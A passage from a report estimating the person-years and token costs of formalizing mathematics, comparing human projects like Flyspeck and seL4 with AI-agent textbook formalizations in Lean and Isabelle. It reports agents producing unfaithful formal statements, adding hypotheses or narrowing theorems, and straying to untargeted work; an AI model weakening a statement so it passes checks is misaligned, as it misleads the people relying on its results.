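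Spread over 300 pages, 20 person-years is about 15 working days a page, three times the week per page that Hales called the standard benchmark. But the team also had to verify about 40,000 lines of computer code that the original proof relied on. At a week a page, the text alone would have taken about 7 person-years, leaving 13 for everything else. Hales also spent much of his time on mathematics. Each week he asked whether revising the proof or formalizing the existing one would advance the project more, and until shortly before the end the answer was always to revise. The revised text grew to nearly 600 pages, and he feared it would reach 1,000, until he shortened it by adopting Christian Marchal's new way of dividing up space.

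Author lists don't help much in estimating the effort behind projects that lack a figure. Flyspeck had 22 authors over eleven years, or 242 author-years, and took 20 work-years, which is 8% of that total. The Carleson project had 14 authors over thirteen months, or about 15 author-years. It took a little over 1 person-year if they gave the same 8% of their time, and 15 if they all worked full time. The lower end is probably too low, since a thirteen-month project needs more of each person's time than an eleven-year one, but the data don't narrow the range further.

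Source pages are also hard to count. The Carleson project began with a 30-page proof written for experts in harmonic analysis. After a very brief attempt to formalize it directly, the team decided that it needed a blueprint, a version so detailed that a non-expert could follow any one lemma without understanding the whole. Becker, van Doorn and colleagues published the blueprint in 2024 as *Carleson operators on doubling metric measure spaces*. It is at least 126 pages long, more than four times the length of the original proof. A 2025 research paper with the same title takes 40 pages. The 35,600 lines of Lean therefore come to about 1,190 per page of the original, 890 per page of the 2025 paper, or at most 280 per page of the blueprint. The odd order theorem, whose two main sources are detailed monographs, took about 160 lines per page. Textbooks resemble the monographs and the blueprint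 more than they resemble research papers, so the lower figures are the better guide for a library built from textbooks.

### The closest comparisons

These six theorems are mostly pure mathematics. Two older projects are closer to what a safety proof would use because they deal with differential equations and the errors that arise in solving them by computer.

Between about 2009 and 2013, Sylvie Boldo and her co-authors used Rocq to verify a C program that simulates a vibrating string. The string's displacement u obeys the wave equation u_tt = c²·u_xx, where the subscripts stand for second derivatives in time and space. The program replaces both derivatives with differences between neighbouring points on a grid and computes each new row of the grid from the previous two. The proof has to bound both the error from using a grid and the error from rounding.

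Textbooks prove that the grid error shrinks with the square of the spacing if the wave crosses less than one cell per time step. For Boldo and her co-authors, the main difficulty was the notation O(Δx² + Δt²), which means "at most some constant times Δx² + Δt²". On paper, nobody specifies whether the constant may depend on the position and the time. The proof needs one constant that works for every position and time, so the team had to define this uniform version of the notation before they could complete the proof.

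The rounding errors mostly cancel. Boldo proved that each one spreads through the grid as a small disturbance of the string would, so the total grows only with the square of the number of steps. In ordinary double precision, where a single rounding error is about 2⁻⁵³, the bound after 1,000 steps is about 10⁻⁸, even with a constant of 100 in front. The obvious method, taking absolute values at every step, more than doubles the bound each time and makes it useless after some fifty steps. The error bound for Euler's method also becomes too large to be useful over a full day of insulin dosing.

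The team assumed that a smooth exact solution exists, so its proof left out the theory of the wave equation. There seems to be no published estimate of the effort in person-years, but the work had six authors and its publications span about four years. It covered one scheme for one equation in one dimension of space, which a numerical analysis textbook would treat in a few pages.

Fabian Immler's work in Isabelle, by contrast, began with the theory. He and Johannes Hölzl published first results on verified numerical solutions of ordinary differential equations in 2012. By 2018 he had a solver whose output comes with a proof that the true solution lies inside the computed region. He used it to certify the computer calculations in Warwick Tucker's proof that the Lorenz equations, a three-variable model of convection in a fluid, are chaotic. Tucker had divided a small region of starting points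 into many pieces, followed each piece until it returned, and checked where it landed and how far it had stretched. To verify these calculations, Immler formalized how solutions depend on their starting points, the map from one return to the next, Runge–Kutta methods, and a form of arithmetic that tracks error.

That took about six years, judging by publication dates, and Immler did most of the work himself. Others could use the resulting library, and Immler and Yong Kiam Tan later built on it to prove the Poincaré–Bendixson theorem, which restricts the long-run behaviour of systems in the plane. Boldo's project shows how much work a single numerical method takes when the surrounding theory is missing. Immler's is closer to what the library for guaranteed-safe AI would require.

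Recent analysis projects in Lean met some of the same difficulties. Becker and colleagues could not leave constants unspecified, because the formalizers would then have had to work out how large each one needed to be and how they depended on each other. The blueprint therefore gives every constant explicitly, with bounds as large as 2 raised to the power 443a³, where a is a fixed whole number. The team defined each constant in terms of the ones it depended on, so that correcting one lemma adjusted the constants in all the later ones. After finishing, they changed a single number in a definition and found that every proof still worked with 46 in place of 443. A bound with a smaller constant is useful to an engineer because it permits a less cautious controller.

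They also lost time converting between types of number. Lean has separate types for the real numbers, the non-negative reals, and the non-negative reals with infinity added. A supremum or an integral is often easiest to handle in the last of these, but Lean's automation for inequalities works best on ordinary reals. Converting between them requires proofs that quantities are finite or non-negative, which textbooks don't write out. Stochastic calculus needs many of these proofs, as well as many proofs that functions are measurable or integrable, which analysts usually leave to the reader.

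Massot and colleagues needed to differentiate an integral whose upper limit and integrand both depend on a parameter, using a rule that is standard in calculus courses. Mathlib had a good theory of integration but nothing on integrals with parameters, a gap that would directly affect a control engineer. The team wrote the missing theory for general use, which meant proving a version with assumptions so weak that they could not find it in any textbook. About two thirds of the code from their project has gone or will go into Mathlib.

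### seL4 and the verification burden

Proofs about AI systems will also have to cover software. People usually compare how hard programs are to verify by their verification burden, which is the effort needed to prove a program correct divided by the effort needed to write it with the minimum acceptable testing. If a program takes one month to write and ten to prove correct, its verification burden is 10.

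The standard example is seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system that controls access to the hardware). A team in Australia proved in Isabelle that seL4's roughly 8,700 lines of C do what an abstract specification requires. The usual figures are 20 person-years for the proof and 4 for the implementation, so the verification burden, the ratio of the two, is 5.

The seL4 team's 2009 paper qualifies both figures. The 4 person-years is an estimate from a model that predicts effort from lines of code. The team actually spent about 2.2 person-years designing and writing the kernel, which gives a burden of 9. But about 9 of the 20 person-years went into tools and libraries that other projects could use, and counting only the remaining 11 brings the burden back to 5. The team expected a second kernel of the same kind to need about 6 person-years of proof, a burden of about 3. The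 burden of 9 suits the first project in a field, and the lower ones suit projects that can reuse existing tools and libraries.

Proof size does not grow in proportion to program size. In 2015 Daniel Matichuk and his co-authors, a group that included members of the seL4 team, studied what it does depend on. They analysed 15,018 lemmas, with about 215,000 lines of proof, from seL4 and two other large software verifications in Isabelle. They measured the size of a statement by counting every concept it relies on, directly or through a chain of definitions. Proof length grew roughly with the square of this count, so a statement that relies on twice as many concepts tends to need a proof four times as long. The group's earlier work had found that effort rises in proportion to proof length.

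The quadratic rule may not hold for applied mathematics. In software verification, much of a proof consists of unfolding definitions and checking cases, so a longer chain of definitions means a longer proof. Commelin and Topaz point out that in mathematics the two can be unrelated. Anyone who knows the natural numbers can understand Fermat's Last Theorem, but its proof draws on several fields. If the rule did hold, the theorems that take the most work would be those whose statements draw on the most definitions, such as an existence theorem for stochastic equations with random jumps, and planners could rank them before anybody wrote a proof. The rule is probably most useful for work specific to one system, such as proving that a particular pump satisfies the conditions of a general theorem.

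### Person-years per thousand lines

Three projects have figures for both effort and size. The third is the longest of Bernstein's proofs from the previous section, counting his "few weeks" as four.

| Project | Person-years | Formal lines | Person-years per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4, with tools and libraries | 20 | 200,000 | 0.10 |
| Flyspeck | 20 | 500,000 | 0.04 |
| Bernstein's longest proof | 0.09 | 9,951 | 0.009 |

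At 45 characters per line, Wiedijk's 2.5 person-years per megabyte comes to about 0.11 person-years per thousand lines, close to seL4's figure. But the highest figure in the table is about eleven times the lowest. This spread has several causes, and one is how people write proof scripts. Hales had macros that let him generate long scripts with few keystrokes, so some of Flyspeck's half a million lines took little effort to write.

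Missing prerequisites are probably the largest cause of the differences in effort. Without the 9 person-years spent on tools and libraries, seL4 took 0.055 person-years per thousand lines, close to Flyspeck's rate. The odd order team, unlike Bernstein, had to develop libraries on group theory, linear algebra, algebraic numbers and Galois theory. The whole development was roughly 150,000 lines, and nearly three quarters of it was material outside the two monographs. Wehr objects to counting such work when the aim is to settle whether a disputed proof is right, and calls it perfectionism to prove lemmas that are much more obvious than the main result. That is fair for a disputed proof, but an unproved lemma about stopping times would leave a gap in every safety proof that used it.

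There is less evidence on how much effort it takes to learn a proof assistant, because few teams record that effort separately. Hales chose HOL Light partly because it is easy to learn, but he still spent much of his time searching for theorems, since a proof script must cite nearly every theorem by name. He recorded about ten thousand of his searches. The Carleson team relaxed its style rules for project-specific material so that a wider range of people could contribute. One member, Floris van Doorn, formalized most of the statements in advance, so newcomers could pick a single lemma and prove it. Applied mathematicians would need the same help, because few of them have used a proof assistant.

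Checking a proof's computations can take more work than formalizing its text. Flyspeck had to check nearly a thousand inequalities in up to six variables, which the team split into more than 23,000 cases, as well as 43,078 linear programs. HOL Light does not rely on the computer's own arithmetic, so each addition and multiplication has to be a small proof. Alexey Solovyev built tables of sums and products inside the system and worked out in advance how many digits each step needed. Even then, the inequalities took about 5,000 processor-hours. Hales spent months reworking them until an ordinary program could check them in about ten hours. He also found it a "very unpleasant experience" to verify a program he had written years earlier without formalization in mind. Engineers who want guarantees for existing control software will often have to verify programs written the same way.

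Coordination also takes time. Hales and colleagues split their project between two proof assistants, classifying certain graphs in Isabelle and doing everything else in HOL Light. No available tool could move the Isabelle proof into HOL Light, so the team translated the statement of the classification by hand, which Hales considers the project's weakest link. Contributors also used three slightly different list libraries, which someone had to reconcile. The Carleson project avoided most of this by using one proof assistant, one library and one public list of tasks. But it had to change basic definitions in Mathlib, and generalizing lemmas for one such change touched about 2,500 lines. More than a year after finishing the proof, the team is still moving its general material into Mathlib, with 111 contributions accepted and five under review.

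All these projects finished. Teams that give up seldom write papers about it, so the published figures understate how much work it takes to attempt a formalization. They may also overstate the work for a textbook chapter, which is easier per page than a theorem that exhausted a panel of referees. Famous theorems also attract contributors. Flyspeck drew groups in Munich, Hanoi and Pittsburgh, and 14 people outside the core Carleson team made small contributions, but a chapter on the stability of time-stepping methods is unlikely to attract many volunteers. Without volunteers, somebody has to pay for the work. In 2008 Hales estimated that formalizing a page would cost $150 in outsourced wages, or $60,000 for a 400-page textbook. For stochastic calculus, that assumes someone able to formalize it would work for $150 a week.

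## How far have AI systems cut the time and the cost?

Since late 2025, AI systems have formalized whole textbooks, including the kind of chapter that volunteers skip. In the best-documented case, AI agents took a week and about $100,000 to formalize a 500-page textbook that would take about 15 person-years at Wiedijk's rate. The saving in time is much larger than the saving in money, and both depend heavily on the baseline.

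### One agent and a repeated prompt

The simplest method uses a single agent, which is a language model that can edit files and run programs. Urban (2026), in *130k Lines of Formal Topology in Two Weeks*, used one to formalize the 241 pages of general topology in a standard textbook by James Munkres. The agent ran mostly on OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.2 and wrote in Megalodon, a little-known proof assistant. Whenever the screen had not changed for a minute, a script sent the agent the same prompt to read a file of instructions and keep working. Urban estimates that the script sent this prompt 1,000 to 2,000 times between 22 December 2025 and 4 January 2026. In those two weeks the agent wrote about 130,000 lines.

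Urban's subscription cost $200 a month, so two weeks cost him about $100. AI companies also sell usage by the token, a fragment of a word, and for three days Urban logged every hour what his tokens would have cost at list price. The total was about $890, or roughly $4,200 over two weeks at the same pace. The list price is a better basis for planning a larger project, because subscriptions have weekly limits, which Urban reached in both weeks, and nobody knows how long companies will sell them so cheaply.

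The formalization of the book was also unfinished at 130,000 lines. By 18 February the project had passed 350,000 lines and the agent was still working. Kaliszyk (2026) says in the lecture slides *Formal Proof with LLMs* that the general topology took a few months to finish.

Some of that work was wasted because of the order of the textbook. Munkres proves the Tietze extension theorem, which extends a continuous function from a closed set to the whole space, in section 35. The proof sums an infinite series of functions and relies on facts about complete spaces that don't appear until section 43. Without them, the agent worked out the first 12 terms one at a time, writing about 6,000 lines that the final argument didn't need. It then proved the missing facts and finished the theorem. The proof took about 20 hours and came to 10,369 lines.

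Bryant, Huerta y Munive and colleagues (2026), in *Munkres' General Topology Autoformalized in Isabelle/HOL*, repeated the experiment on the same 241 pages in March 2026. ChatGPT 5.2 wrote the definitions, the statements and many of the proofs, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 completed the rest. The agents eventually wrote every new proof as a skeleton, with `sorry` in place of each step's proof. Isabelle's sledgehammer, a tool that passes a step to several automatic provers, then tried to fill the gaps, and where it failed the agent split the step into smaller ones. After 24 active days the formalization had 85,472 lines and no `sorry` left. The Tietze theorem took 324 lines, or about 3,600 with everything in its section. It was this short partly because Isabelle's library already contained the analysis it needs.

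The Claude phase would have cost $8,895 at list price, but the subscription cost about $160. The 12 days with ChatGPT add about $3,600 if they cost the same per day as Urban's run, which used the same model in the same way. The total is then about $12,500, or about $50 a page.

### Dividing the work among thousands of agents

A single agent has to work through a book one step at a time. Larger systems run many agents at once and organize them much as software companies organize programmers.

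Suppose the source were a control theory textbook with a chapter on invariant sets. One agent lists the chapter's definitions and theorems. Another writes them in Lean, including the definition of an invariant set and the statement of Nagumo's theorem, with `sorry` in place of each proof. Several agents can then work on different proofs at the same time, each in its own copy of the project, because a later proof can use an earlier theorem that still has a `sorry`. When an agent finishes, reviewing agents check whether the statement matches the textbook and whether the code is good enough for others to use. If they approve, the change joins a queue, and the system merges it into the shared copy if the whole project still compiles with it.

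In *Automatic Textbook Formalization*, Gloeckle, Rammal and colleagues (2026) used this method at Meta on a graduate textbook of algebraic combinatorics of about 500 pages. They marked 340 definitions and theorems as targets, leaving out lemmas that serve only one proof. About 30,000 agents running Claude Opus 4.5 formalized all 340 in a week, in about 130,000 lines of Lean. Of these agents, 85 wrote the initial statements, about 8,700 worked on proofs, 6,500 dealt with problems that other agents had reported, and 13,600 reviewed. The reviewers used about 6% of the tokens.

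These 30,000 agents wrote only about twice as many lines per week as Urban's one. The comparison favors Urban's agent, which left many of its theorems without proofs, but bottlenecks did slow the combinatorics project. Every change had to pass through a single queue, and other changes often made it out of date before it reached the front, so an agent had to redo part of it. The eight computers also shared one file system, which timed out under the load. Agents sometimes worked on theorems that the textbook only mentions, and began building a theory of domino tilings without being asked to.

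*M2F* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) separated the stages more strictly. Its system first wrote every statement and repaired the project until it compiled with `sorry` in the proofs. It then froze the statements and replaced the `sorry`s with proofs. At both stages it kept an edit only if Lean's output showed an improvement, such as fewer errors or fewer missing proofs. Freezing the statements stops an agent from weakening a theorem to make it easier to prove, but a statement that was wrong at the start stays wrong. In about three weeks the system produced 153,853 lines from 312 pages of real analysis, 140 pages of convex analysis and 27 pages of research papers. Gloeckle and colleagues object that Mathlib already covers much of the analysis.

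Meta's second system, AutoformBot, produced the Atlas library of 26 textbooks with Claude Opus 4.6, taking about a week per book. It keeps a graph of which theorems depend on which, and assigns an agent to study each failed attempt and write a guide for the next one. *Formalizing Mathematics at Scale* reports several tests of the system, all on one short combinatorics text. With a fixed token budget, the full system completed 77% of the target statements. It completed 57% without the agents that study failures and 51% without the checks that follow each merge. The choice of model mattered as much. With a larger budget, the system completed 92% of the statements using Claude and 46% using Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

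Across the 26 books, AutoformBot completed 2,855 of 4,007 statements, or 71%. The rate ranged from 99% for real analysis to 40% for a course on representations of Lie groups. Meta stopped each run when further successes began to need exponentially more computing, and moved the budget to another book. Three AI judges score each statement, one on faithfulness, one on the integrity of the proof and one on the quality of the code, and the statement counts as complete if each judge gives it at least three out of five. It can count as complete even if it relies on another target that still has a `sorry`, so fewer than 71% may be fully proved. Human experts checked one of these books, and others checked the Isabelle topology. Both groups found some formal statements that differ from the originals.

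### What the tokens cost

Gloeckle and colleagues give two prices for their book, $430,000 and about $100,000. The agents read 83 billion tokens and wrote 561 million. The figures imply $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written, which makes $416,000 for reading and $14,000 for writing. Reading costs so much because a model rereads the whole conversation each time it acts. If each step adds m tokens, an agent that takes T steps reads

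m·T(T + 1)/2

tokens in total. These agents averaged about 55 steps, so each one read about 1,530m tokens of a conversation only 55m long.

AI companies charge a tenth of the usual price for rereading text they have stored, or cached. The logs didn't record how much this discount saved, so Gloeckle and colleagues estimated it. They priced each new token at three times the usual rate, which covers reading it at the usual rate and storing it for an hour at twice that rate, and each rereading at a tenth. The cost per agent is then 0.1 × 1,530m + 3 × 55m, or the price of about 317m tokens at the usual rate, which is 21% of the price without caching. That reduces the $416,000 to about $86,000 and the total to $100,000. The formula treats every conversation as equally long, although their lengths varied. Repeating the calculation for each type of agent gives about $91,000.

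Meta reports AutoformBot's total usage as the equivalent of 183 billion ordinary input tokens and gives no dollar figure. At $5 per million, a price consistent with Bryant and colleagues' bill for the same model, the whole library cost about $916,000, or $35,000 a book, $224 a page and $320 for each completed statement. The combinatorics textbook cost about $200 a page and $300 a target, so the two projects' average costs are close.

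The cost varied widely from one book to another. By the same arithmetic, real analysis cost about $2,900, or $17 per completed statement. The Lie groups course cost about $227,000, or $3,100 per completed statement, and 60% of its statements were still incomplete. A planner who relies on the average could therefore misjudge the cost of any one subject by a factor of ten or more.

*Formalizing Mathematics at Scale* estimates that AutoformBot is already cheaper per line than human experts. Its library cost about $1.90 a line. Assuming a person-year costs $100,000, seL4 cost about $10 a line, Flyspeck $4, and the longest of Bernstein's proofs $0.90. On these figures, AutoformBot was cheaper than seL4 and Flyspeck but not Bernstein, who had the advantage of formalizing his own theorems.

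Formalization could get cheaper even if the models don't improve. About half the tokens that Gloeckle and colleagues' agents read went to agents that lost their work when the system restarted. Gloeckle and colleagues think that fixing the faults and keeping the agents to their targets could make the same approach three to ten times cheaper, which would put the textbook at $10,000 to $33,000. The closest comparison from AutoformBot is a 49-page set of notes on the same subject, which cost about $147 a page to formalize. That is about a quarter less per page than the textbook, well short of a threefold reduction, though the notes may be harder per page.

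### Lines per page

| Project | Source pages | Formal lines | Lines per page | Time | Cost at list price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topology, Urban | 241 | 130,000 (unfinished) | 540 | 2 weeks | about $4,200 |
| Topology, Bryant and colleagues | 241 | 85,472 | 355 | 24 active days | about $12,500 |
| Combinatorics, Gloeckle and colleagues | about 500 | 130,000 | 260 | 1 week | about $100,000 |
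| Analysis, Wang and colleagues | 479 | 153,853 | 320 | about 3 weeks | measured in Lean checks |
| 26 textbooks, AutoformBot | about 4,090 | 483,918 | 118 | about a week each | about $916,000 |
| Sphere packing, Math, Inc. | 40 | 200,000 | 5,000 | – | undisclosed |

A dash means the figure isn't in the works cited here, and every dollar figure is an estimate.

The formalization of the combinatorics textbook has 260 lines per page, which is close to what Wiedijk would have predicted. At 45 characters a line, that is about 11.7 kilobytes. He allowed 3 kilobytes for a page of ordinary text, so the formal text is about 3.9 times as long, against his factor of 4. The agents saved time by writing formal text faster than people do, not by writing less of it.

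AutoformBot's books average only about 19,000 lines, a seventh of the combinatorics textbook's total, mostly because the books are shorter. Nearly all are lecture notes from MIT, and they average 157 pages, less than a third of the textbook's 500. They also have fewer than half as many lines per page, for several reasons. Meta's count leaves out comments and blank lines, which the other counts probably include. The agents did not complete 29% of the statements, and many of those would have needed the most new theory. In some subjects there was little to write because Mathlib already had the material. Functional analysis took 11 lines a page and real analysis 24, while algebraic geometry took 435.

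Wang and colleagues' source was about two thirds real analysis, and their system still wrote 320 lines a page. Part of the gap may come from what each project chose to formalize, but it suggests that lines per page depend as much on how far a system reuses the existing library as on how difficult the mathematics is. Two proofs of Urysohn's metrization theorem, which gives conditions under which a space has a notion of distance, show the same effect. In the Isabelle topology, Bryant and colleagues' agents defined the basic notions themselves, and their proof took 1,196 lines. Lawrence Paulson used the same Claude model with Isabelle's own topology library and got a proof in 275 lines after about two and a half hours.

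The sphere packing project is the extreme case. Math, Inc. used its proprietary system, Gauss, to formalize a strong form of the prime number theorem, which describes how closely a formula approximates the number of primes up to a given size. It then used Gauss to complete formal proofs of the densest sphere packings in 8 and 24 dimensions. *Formalizing Mathematics at Scale* describes both as hybrids of manual and automatic work, and human experts had set up and begun the sphere packing project before Gauss took over. According to Gloeckle and colleagues, Gauss turned 40 pages of research articles into 200,000 lines of Lean.

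At 260 to 320 lines a page, 200,000 lines would cover 625 to 770 pages of textbook mathematics, and the articles account for only 40 of them. The rest is probably background that the articles take for granted, such as the theory of modular forms (highly symmetric functions from number theory), and some of it must be repetition that a careful human would have removed. The figure of 5,000 lines a page therefore doesn't mean that the articles are twenty times as dense as a textbook. By this estimate, the two proofs needed about one and a half to two textbooks' worth of missing foundations.

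The same would happen with a safety proof. A paper on neural certificates may be ten pages long, but if the library has no stochastic calculus, somebody has to pay to formalize that first. Gloeckle and colleagues argue for formalizing textbooks before research papers, so that the cost of formalizing a new paper depends on its length and not on everything it cites. They estimate that the shared background of modern mathematics fills 1,000 to 10,000 textbooks. At $100,000 each, formalizing them would cost between $100 million and $1 billion.

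### Three measures of the speedup

The combinatorics textbook is the best example for measuring the speedup because the agents completed every target and the team published its token counts. At Wiedijk's rate, formalizing 500 pages takes about 15 person-years, or 26,400 hours at 220 eight-hour days a year. The table again assumes that a person-year costs $100,000.

| Measure | People | AI agents | Ratio |
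|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar time, one person | 15 years | 1 week | 780 |
| Calendar time, 15 people | 1 year | 1 week | 52 |
| Money, with caching | $1.5 million | $100,000 | 15 |
| Money, without caching | $1.5 million | $430,000 | 3.5 |
| Human hours, supervision only | 26,400 | 40 | 660 |
| Human hours, with building the system | 26,400 | 3,100 | 8.5 |

Calendar time fell the most because a company can run thousands of agents at once, whereas hiring and coordinating even 15 people who know both Lean and combinatorics would be difficult. The ratio of 52 assumes that those 15 people could divide the book perfectly, so it understates the reduction. Adding more agents is unlikely to bring another large gain, because some theorems have to wait for others and every change has to be compatible with the rest of the project. In AutoformBot's tests, three or five agents competing on each task had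 completed 62 to 68% of the targets after four hours, compared with 44% for one agent per task.

The cost fell much less because each page still uses tokens, so the total grows with the number of pages. Running agents in parallel doesn't reduce it much. Of the three measures, cost takes the least guesswork to scale up to the applied mathematics that remains to be formalized, provided the subject resembles those already tried.

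The two figures for human hours are guesses, because Gloeckle and colleagues did not report their hours. They describe their input as negligible, with a few changes to prompts and software and a few pauses to have agents write status reports. The lower figure, 40 hours, is the time one person would have spent watching the run full time for the week. The larger figure adds three months of work by each of the seven authors to build the system. Because Meta released the software, a second team would not have to repeat most of that work, and the ratio should move from 8.5 towards 660 as people formalize more books with it.

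Bryant and colleagues' log gives some support for the supervision figure. In the Claude phase, a script sent 635 of the 764 messages to the agent and a person wrote the other 129, of which 59 were corrections, such as telling it to stop using a tactic that ran forever. If each of the 129 messages took ten minutes, which is an arbitrary assumption, they took about 21 hours in total. The log doesn't cover the time people spent writing instructions and tools or reviewing the finished definitions by hand. The combinatorics table also excludes the cost of tidying the result, in which different agents had written conflicting definitions of the same objects.

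All these ratios also depend on Wiedijk's rate, which is about 25 years old and the slowest of those in use. At the rate Avigad and Harrison gave for an expert in ideal circumstances, the same 500 pages would take 2.3 to 4.5 person-years and cost $230,000 to $450,000. The agents would then cost between a fifth and half as much as the people with caching, and about the same or up to twice as much without it. This is consistent with Gloeckle and colleagues, who claim only that the agents cost the same as or less than a team of human experts. At Hales's rate of $150 a page, which assumed very low wages, the book would cost $75,000, less than the agents.

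## Do the gains hold in applied mathematics?

Most of these prices come from topology, combinatorics, analysis and algebra, where existing libraries contain much of the background. By the autumn of 2026, AI systems were finishing very long proofs in pure mathematics. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) reports that Claude completed a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, about fourteen million lines long, in eleven days. The same article describes theoretical physics as "among the most depleted regions of the library", and several of the twelve applied fields are probably covered no better.

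The closest test so far comes from numerical analysis. In *Formalizing Numerical Analysis*, Meek, Ge and colleagues (2026) had AI agents formalize a textbook that Mathlib barely covers, then checked how many of the formal statements matched the book. The agents formalized just over half of the book's statements, but fewer than a third of the book's statements had a formal version that passed the check.

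### The textbook and the agents

John Butcher's *Numerical Methods for Ordinary Differential Equations* covers methods that solve an equation by stepping forward in time, the simplest being Euler's. Anyone simulating the insulin pump would rely on the book's theorems about error and stability.

Meek and colleagues ran their agents in a loop and called the result OpenMath. At the start of each cycle, a planning agent read the remaining `sorry`s and the recent reports and wrote instructions. A working agent then stated a theorem in full, checked that it compiled with `sorry` in place of the proof, and filled the gaps one at a time. An evaluating agent scored the progress from −2 to 2. After four consecutive scores of zero or below, a consulting agent suggested a different approach. The agents had no memory between cycles, so they passed information on through files. Claude Opus 4.6 ran the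 planning and working agents, and a Claude Sonnet model did the scoring. An ordinary program enforced two rules. Changed files had to compile before the working agent could save them to the project, and the total number of `sorry`s could not rise without a stated reason.

The loop ran for 388 cycles, or 215 to 270 active hours spread over about three weeks, and produced 59,340 lines. It used 5.73 billion tokens, 5.4 billion of them cached text that the agents reread. At the list prices in the previous section, the rereading would cost about $2,700, the 33 million output tokens about $800, and the remaining 300 million or so tokens $1,500 to $3,000, depending on the rate for storing them. The total is about $5,000 to $6,500, compared with about $100,000 for the combinatorics textbook.

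Butcher's book has 175 numbered statements. The agents fully proved 84 of them (48%) and stated another 12 with at least one `sorry` left, so 96 statements (55%) have a Lean version. Four of the five chapters are more than 74% formalized. The chapter on Runge–Kutta methods, which evaluate the equation several times within each step to get a more accurate answer, is only 34.8% formalized. The published percentages imply that this chapter contains at least half of the book's statements. An engineer would also need this chapter most, because Runge–Kutta methods are the standard way to simulate a system like the pump.

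### Checking the statements against the book

No algorithm can decide in general whether a formal statement matches one in ordinary language, as *AIProver* (2026) notes, so a person or a language model has to judge. Meek and colleagues used a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. It answered two questions for each pair of statements, and the answers determined the verdict.

| Does the Lean statement imply the book's? | Does the book's statement imply the Lean one? | Verdict |
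|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Faithful |
| Yes | No | Stronger, which is acceptable |
| No | Either | Different |

The questions are too easy if taken literally, because any proved theorem implies any other. The rubric therefore also requires the theorems to have similar meanings. In effect, the model has to judge whether someone who had only the Lean theorem could derive the textbook theorem without new mathematics.

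Meek and colleagues repeated the check with a different method. A model translated each Lean statement back into ordinary mathematics without seeing the book, and a model from another company, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, compared the translation with the original. They also applied both checks to two projects from the previous section, the analysis textbooks that Wang and colleagues formalized and the combinatorics textbook.

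| Project | Pairs judged | Faithful | Stronger | Different | Different, by back-translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical analysis, Meek and colleagues | 95 | 54% | 4% | 42% | 40% |
| Analysis, Wang and colleagues | 1,864 | 73% | 2% | 25% | 26% |
| Combinatorics, Gloeckle and colleagues | 1,438 | 82% | 1% | 18% | 19% |

The analysis row is weaker evidence than it looks. Wang and colleagues published only the Lean code, so for 1,834 of the 1,864 pairs the judge compared each statement with a comment that the same AI system had written above it. If the system misread the book and repeated the error in both the comment and the statement, the judge would rate the pair as faithful.

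When the judge marked a numerical analysis statement as different, it was usually because the Lean version covered only part of it. Butcher's Definition 312A introduces three related quantities, and the Lean version defines one. Other statements gained a hypothesis. In the book, Theorem 514A has no condition on the norm of a certain matrix, but the Lean version requires the user to supply a bound on it. The agents named this hypothesis `h_norm_obligation`, which suggests that they were supposed to prove it. The extra hypothesis means the theorem applies to fewer cases, and an engineer would have to prove the bound before using it.

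Theorem 550A has a different problem. Butcher states it for a special kind of n × n matrix, where n is arbitrary. The Lean project contains seven separate theorems, one for each n from 1 to 7. Lean accepts all seven, and they are true, but they don't cover any larger n.

Two members of the team who know Lean then graded 20 of the verdicts. They agreed with all ten acceptable verdicts in their sample and eight of the ten "different" ones. In the other two cases, the judge had misinterpreted a Lean convention. Butcher calls a matrix stable if some constant bounds all its powers. The Lean definition takes the constant as an input, and adding "there exists a constant such that" in front of it gives Butcher's version. The judge treated the input as an extra hypothesis.

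The judge also marked Theorem 523A as "different" because the Lean version leaves out a hypothesis that the identity doesn't need. By the table of verdicts, the Lean version should count as "stronger".

The judge may also overcount because textbooks often state an assumption once, at the start of a chapter, and rely on it from then on. The judge saw each statement with at most 2,000 characters of the surrounding text, so it could easily mistake a standing assumption for one the agents had added. Sometimes the book itself leaves out a hypothesis that a theorem needs, as *From Lecture Notes to Lean* (2026) found when formalizing a probability textbook.

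The overall share of divergent statements seems more reliable than any single verdict. The two methods put that share at 42% and 40%, but they agree on only 73% of the 95 statements. Two judges who labeled statements "different" at random at those rates would agree on 52%.

These figures suggest that the agents formalized 31% of the book correctly (55 of 175 statements), since the judge passed 51 statements as faithful and 4 as stronger. If the judge was wrong about one in five of the 40 it failed, as it was in the sample of ten, another 8 statements are acceptable and the share rises to 36%. The share could also be lower, because some of the 55 may be among the 12 statements that still contain a `sorry`. If all 12 are, only 43 statements (25%) are both faithful and proved. Meek and colleagues contradict the count of 12 elsewhere in the same paper, where they report no `sorry`s in the project.

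### Is missing background the cause?

Meek and colleagues suggest that the 24-point difference between their project and the combinatorics textbook is plausibly due to how much of each subject Mathlib covers. That is a reasonable guess, but the two projects differed in many other ways.

| | Numerical analysis | Combinatorics |
|---|---|---|
| Model that did most of the work | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
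| Organization | one loop with four roles | about 30,000 agents |
| Tokens | 5.7 billion | about 84 billion |
| Tokens per statement attempted | 33 million | 246 million |
| Review during the run | scores for progress | reviewers compared statements with the book |
| Statements formalized | 55% | all 340 targets |
| Judged different | 42% | 18% |

The difference in models can't explain the gap, because the numerical analysis project used the newer model. The difference in token budgets could explain a lot of it. The combinatorics agents used seven or eight times as many tokens per statement, some of them on reviewers that looked for unfaithful statements. The evaluating agent in Meek and colleagues' loop scored progress instead.

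Some of the evidence does point to missing background theory. The numerical analysis project needed about 620 lines per formalized statement, compared with about 380 for combinatorics, as expected if the agents had to build more of the theory themselves. Meek and colleagues also examined 30 places in the two projects where a proof did not use an earlier result that the book relies on. In 24 of them, the agents had used an existing Mathlib lemma instead, an option that is less often available in subjects missing from Mathlib. Likewise, the single system behind Meta's Atlas library did far better on real analysis than on Lie groups.

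Other evidence points away from Mathlib's coverage as the explanation. Lean has a search command that tries to prove a theorem from a single existing result, and with Mathlib alone it could replace only 4% of the combinatorics proofs and 2% of the numerical analysis ones. So the combinatorics agents weren't mostly repeating what was already there. Within Butcher's book, the same agents did more than twice as well on four chapters as on the fifth, although Mathlib has little on any of them. The fifth has the deepest theory, including a group structure on the methods, so depth may matter as much as coverage.

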